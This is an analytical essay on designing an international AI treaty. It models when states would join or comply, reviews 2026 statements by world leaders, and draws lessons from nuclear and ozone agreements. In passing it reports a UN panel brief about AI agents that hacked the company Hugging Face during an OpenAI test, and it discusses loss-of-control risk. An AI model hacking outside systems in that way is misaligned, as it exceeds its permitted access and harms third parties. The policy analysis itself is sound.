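North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, broke it and later left. Joining a treaty and complying with it are separate choices, and a rule that encourages one can discourage the other. For example, a heavy penalty deters cheating but may keep an honest government from joining because it fears a false accusation.

### Joining and complying

A small model makes this conflict easier to see. Gains and losses are in the same invented units.

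| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | What a member gains by cheating | 10 |
| p | Probability that a cheat gets caught and punished | 0.5 or 0.9 |
| q | Probability that an honest member gets punished by mistake | 0.1 |
| b | Net benefit of membership, leaving false alarms aside | 1.5 |
| F | Penalty | Set by the treaty |

A member complies if g ≤ p × F. A state joins if b > q × F.

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating and 1.5 from honest membership, and an honest member has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 to deter cheating. An honest state would then expect to lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 through false alarms, which is more than it gains from membership, so it stays out. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats, a penalty of about 11.1 is enough. The expected loss falls to about 1.1, and the state joins.

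A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if p is greater than q × g ÷ b, which here is two thirds. Fewer false alarms would also help, since the state would join with p still at 0.5 if q fell below 7.5%. Negotiators therefore have more to gain from accurate inspections than from harsher penalties.

The first condition slightly understates the penalty needed, because an honest member also risks punishment, and only the difference between p and q deters cheating. Correcting for this raises the two penalties to 25 and 12.5 but doesn't change the state's choices. A bigger problem is that nobody may be able to impose a large penalty on a great power. If F could not exceed 8, even perfect detection would not deter a government that expected to gain 10.

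### A stability analysis for two rivals

The United States and China would probably punish each other's violations mainly by abandoning the agreement. Aarne and Petrie analyse this case in an appendix to their work on chips that enforce rules. They assume two evenly matched powers, each of which either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. When one discovers that the other has broken it, it also drops the limits, and an unrestricted race begins.

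The value to each power of a working agreement, U(C), is 1. The analysis has three other inputs:

- U(W), the value of winning the race without a catastrophe
- P(doom), the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as loss of control or a destructive war
- P(W | D), the probability that the first power to cheat wins the race if there is no catastrophe

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The first cheat can therefore expect

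U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D).

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1, since neither side then gains by cheating first. Dividing through gives the highest chance of winning at which a power would still comply:

P(W | D) < 1 ÷ [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

| U(W) | P(doom) | Stable if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
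| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

If P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), cheating is never worthwhile, however large the head start. The paper misprints this threshold as 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%.

Aarne and Petrie's main example is the second row. They think inspectors could probably detect violations fast enough to keep the first cheat's chance well below 74%. For P(doom), they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or more. They argue the risk would be higher in a race.

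The paper's value for U(W) matters more and has less evidence to support it. The paper uses 1.5, which means that a government would get only 50% more value from dominating the world than from keeping its present position. According to the paper itself, U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. At 5, the government would cheat if its chance of winning exceeded 22%, and even very fast detection would leave it with about a 50% chance. The agreement would then hold only if P(doom) exceeded 60%.

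The same calculation applies to joining, except that one side may start ahead. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join under plausible assumptions. In their main example it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for joining. The leader would join if it put P(doom) above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions worth more than 0.08. The rival could offer that much and still do better than in a race, which would be worth only 0.27 to it.

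Whether states join also depends on how the agreement is enforced. If two powers only inspect each other, both keep unrestricted chips and can respond quickly to a violation, but the agreement can suddenly collapse into a fast and dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules prevent most violations. But if one power gets around the controls, its rival's chips are still locked, so the violator may gain a larger advantage than it would under inspections alone.

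Aarne and Petrie call their model simplistic. In it, a race has only two outcomes and any violation ends the agreement, whereas real governments would also argue over refused inspections and minor breaches. The model also treats conquest by a rival as no better than destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% in the main example would fall to 68%. Because nobody can measure how much a president values dominance, the result is best read as a list of what negotiators would have to change.

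### What leaders said in 2026

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he did not want to stifle AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). He also promised that the country would win superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*).

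Two days later Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump had posted about wanting to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by 20 November, after the second meeting, Trump was talking about "joint guardrails". He seems to object to a global authority more than to any bargain with China.

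Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, set out a longer position that month. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warned that AI might develop goals humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. It also accused "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. It said this had damaged the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. A companion article recommended starting with less sensitive subjects, such as public health monitoring and disaster relief. As jacquesthibs points out, the first essay does not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

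Other speakers at the General Assembly wanted more international control than Trump did, but not all wanted the same thing. Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and asked the leading countries to share information about new dangers. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and he preferred cooperation. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global principles, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

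### A ban or domestic rules first

Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 treaty and runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement to prohibit it. Members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to develop it. He believes no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower every government's security forces.

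Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in international cooperation on AI, but says people were just as doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates only from 1968, and deterrence between countries that kept their weapons probably explains much of the restraint.

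*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. More than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to support the British bill, but his government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, would begin with national law. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he calls on every country to require licences before a company develops or releases a model, to make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to exclude unsafe companies from its market. He also wants an immediate halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

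A great advantage of national rules is that a state can adopt them without waiting for a rival to sign a treaty. They would also give a later treaty something to build on, because a government cannot promise to control companies it has no power to control. But a country that halts research alone bears all the disadvantages while others continue. If a country has no frontier developers, excluding foreign ones from its market is the only one of Aguirre's measures likely to influence them.

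### Keeping a lead

The country leading in AI has the most to lose from equal limits. Trump says the United States is winning, and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The stability analysis suggests that the leader may be underestimating the risk of a race, and that its rival can offer concessions in trade or security to make up for the lost advantage.

A state's technological lead can also disappear. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place nuclear technology under an international authority. It would give up its own bombs only once inspections and penalties were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. An AI agreement would have to avoid the same dispute over who goes first, perhaps by dividing the limits into small steps that both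 sides take together.

### Hidden programmes and secrets

States have good historical reason to fear secret programmes. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons work. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments would have little reason to cheat if they understood that superintelligence would kill them too. This may be true of governments that share that belief, but a treaty is most needed to restrain those that do not. What deters them is the risk of detection, which is higher for large data centres than for small ones.

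Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that even an innocent government has to prove its innocence. But it may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes, and its rivals will suspect it of hiding something. Barnett works at the same institute as the drafters of the halt treaty.

Arms control negotiators have found partial ways to protect secrets during inspections. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state under inspection shroud equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. Covers would work well for counting chips, but logging off computers would make it harder to check what they are doing. For that, inspectors would need the more difficult methods that check a computation without revealing it. Companies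 also want to protect their model weights and their customers' data, and they would have to trust a rival country's inspectors not to pass anything to a competitor.

Barnett thinks the START treaties show that enemies can accept intrusive inspections if they fear the alternative enough. But they may not keep accepting them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war against Ukraine.

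### Sovereignty

Trump's phrase about a globalist scheme expresses a fear that foreigners will make rules for Americans. Qiushi makes a similar objection, arguing that every state has the right to choose a form of regulation that suits it and that nobody should impose a single model. The American and Chinese governments therefore agree on this point more than their speeches suggest.

Lawyers usually answer the objection that a treaty gives up sovereignty by saying that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes one, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. Miotti argues, more practically, that a government that superintelligence could overpower would have no sovereignty left to protect. Both answers suit a treaty whose members share control better than one in which the United States and China decide for everyone. A smaller state could reasonably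 ask for a vote or a right to leave before it gave up the same research.

### Disagreement about the risk

The day before Trump spoke, the UN's scientific panel published a brief about AI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. According to Borenstein, the panel warned of a small but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump compared such warnings to predictions about climate change that he considers false. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, thought neither Trump nor Guterres was much help, because Trump treated the risk as "a nonissue" and Guterres made it sound like a science-fiction film.

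Each government decides by its own estimate of the risk, so one sceptic can be enough to prevent an agreement. Suppose two governments both put the value of winning, U(W), at 2, but one puts P(doom) at 33% and the other at 2%. The first would cheat only if its chance of winning exceeded 75%, while the second would cheat if its chance exceeded 51%.

Governments could still agree on measures that make sense even at low estimates of the risk, such as reporting accidents or keeping models away from terrorists. They could also agree to stricter limits that would apply only if a test showed a model to be dangerous. A government that expects never to see such a result should think it gives up little by promising this. But it would have to trust whoever ran the test, and it might reconsider its promise if the result came while it was ahead of its rivals.

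### Domestic politics and ratification

A US president can sign a treaty that the Senate then rejects, as it did with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. AI companies would strongly oppose a treaty that limited their growth. Barnett expects them to lobby harder as they become richer, and voters to resist limits more as they come to depend on AI at work and at home.

The United States can also make international agreements without a treaty vote in the Senate. In 1972, Congress approved the first Soviet-American limits on long-range missile launchers by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. A president can also commit the country alone within existing law, but a successor can easily reverse that commitment, as happened with the Paris climate agreement. A treaty that let people keep using existing models would probably meet less public resistance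 than one that took them away.

### Poorer states

Qiushi cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture investment. Governments without any of these may see a limit on AI training as preserving those countries' advantage. They had a similar complaint about nuclear technology.

Barnett gives two reasons why a treaty should not ignore smaller countries, even though they have no frontier developers to restrain. The number of AI chips in these countries is growing quickly, and a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A country outside the treaty could therefore become a refuge for work that members had banned. Money and access to models would give it a reason to join, but they would have to arrive on time, because a government that did not receive them could leave the treaty and keep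 its chips.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered three things to states that gave up nuclear weapons: assurance that their neighbours had given them up too, access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had better results than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Nearly every state has joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons.

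The rewards for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty have been less reliable than the restrictions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed nuclear trade with India, which got a benefit of treaty membership without joining. The recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and in 2017 a frustrated majority of 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning them. Belfield's chip agreement would also give an outsider the benefits of membership if a supplier made an exception for a favoured ally. Any AI treaty that let two powers keep the strongest models would frustrate other states as the nuclear powers have.

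Security guarantees helped persuade some states to forgo nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone could not. South Korea had a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. It ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure and has relied on the United States for protection since. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A country that stopped AI research in return for a promise of protection would want to know who would fight for it and whether AI had made that protection obsolete.

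### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to persuading states to join. Members agreed to stop buying controlled ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling to them in 1993. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the same limits. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer partners for trade in these chemicals, which gave them more reason to join.

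Poorer countries got ten extra years to meet the limits and, from 1991, help from a fund that richer members financed. China joined that year and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help. Every UN member now belongs. In the simple model, the fund and the trade measures both raised b, the net benefit of joining, without raising the loss from a false alarm.

AI negotiators could copy much of the Montreal Protocol. Members might buy chips and AI services only from one another, exempt outsiders that accepted inspection, and pay for computing centres in poorer countries. But trade measures work only if members control enough of the market. The protocol could not enter into force until countries with two thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting substances had ratified it. An equivalent rule based on ownership of AI compute would require US ratification, since five American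 companies own 71% of that compute. The United States could meet the threshold without China, so negotiators would need a second condition to include both.

The chemicals were also easier to give up. Manufacturers found substitutes for most of them, whereas a company barred from training a larger model has no obvious substitute. Scientists can also detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that someone was producing a banned chemical again, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

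### Starting without the United States and China

In September, Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents, and urged UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain thresholds.

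This call is close to a start on shared oversight, though the word "explore" commits its signatories to little. The range of signatories is encouragingly broad. Kazakhstan, for example, signed both this call and the agreement on China's AI organisation.

A smaller group went further in Paris on 9 November, when Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard form (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies also accepted the principle that national authorities should oversee safety throughout a model's life. Two American frontier developers thus joined a process that their government had not joined,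 though it could still tell them to stop sharing models, as it did with Britain in September.

President Macron has also proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open model, so that nobody becomes a "vassal" of the great powers (iNews24's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날* (2026)). This would reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies but would not slow them down. If the model turned out to have dangerous abilities, its open release could weaken a later agreement, because no one could recall the copies.

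Middle powers have some leverage over the leaders. The Dutch company ASML makes advanced chipmaking machines, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced of them. But ASML builds the light sources for those machines in California, so the United States could retaliate. Taiwan and South Korea, which make the processors and most of the memory, did not sign either text, and both depend on American protection. A middle-power group is therefore unlikely to force a limit on the United States. It could more easily agree on test methods, train inspectors and try out verification on its own data centres. This would lower the false-alarm rate and raise the chance of detection before the two leaders had to decide whether to join.

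### The argument from delay

Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and classifies them by whether anyone could undo them:

| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Better algorithms, release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread across many owners, public dependence on AI |
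| Reversible | 4 | Refusal of inspections, influence of AI companies |

The first row is the core of Barnett's case. A government can reverse a decision about inspections, but it cannot make researchers forget a method or prove that it has deleted a dangerous model. Deletion is hard to prove because ordinary training leaves many copies, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett concludes that governments must act before anyone trains such a model, and that they should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

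Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The halt treaty's 16-chip limit provides a four-year delay. One year of progress would shorten that delay to 16 months at the low estimate and 24 days at the high one. In the joining model, such progress would raise the gain from cheating and lower the chance of detection, so a state that would join today might refuse later.

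However, some conditions for a treaty may improve with time. Verification tools need years of work, and a serious accident could persuade leaders who now dismiss the risk. Opinion can move quickly, as Trump's change of tone between September and November suggests. Delay also gives governments more evidence about whether the feared systems are possible. Because Barnett offers no test for when it is too late, his argument would have supported immediate action in any recent year, and would next year too. The argument is strongest for steps that would be useful even if governments never imposed a ban.

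He recommends several such steps, including a search for existing stocks of chips, mandatory reports from developers, research on monitoring, and information sharing between the United States and China. He says these steps would have few drawbacks now. That is plausible for most of them, but less so for his advice to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. These measures would keep chips easier to count, but they are also the kind of export controls that Qiushi blames for the loss of trust. A government that followed all of his advice might locate the chips but drive away its negotiating partner, unless it offered access to chips in exchange for inspections from the start.
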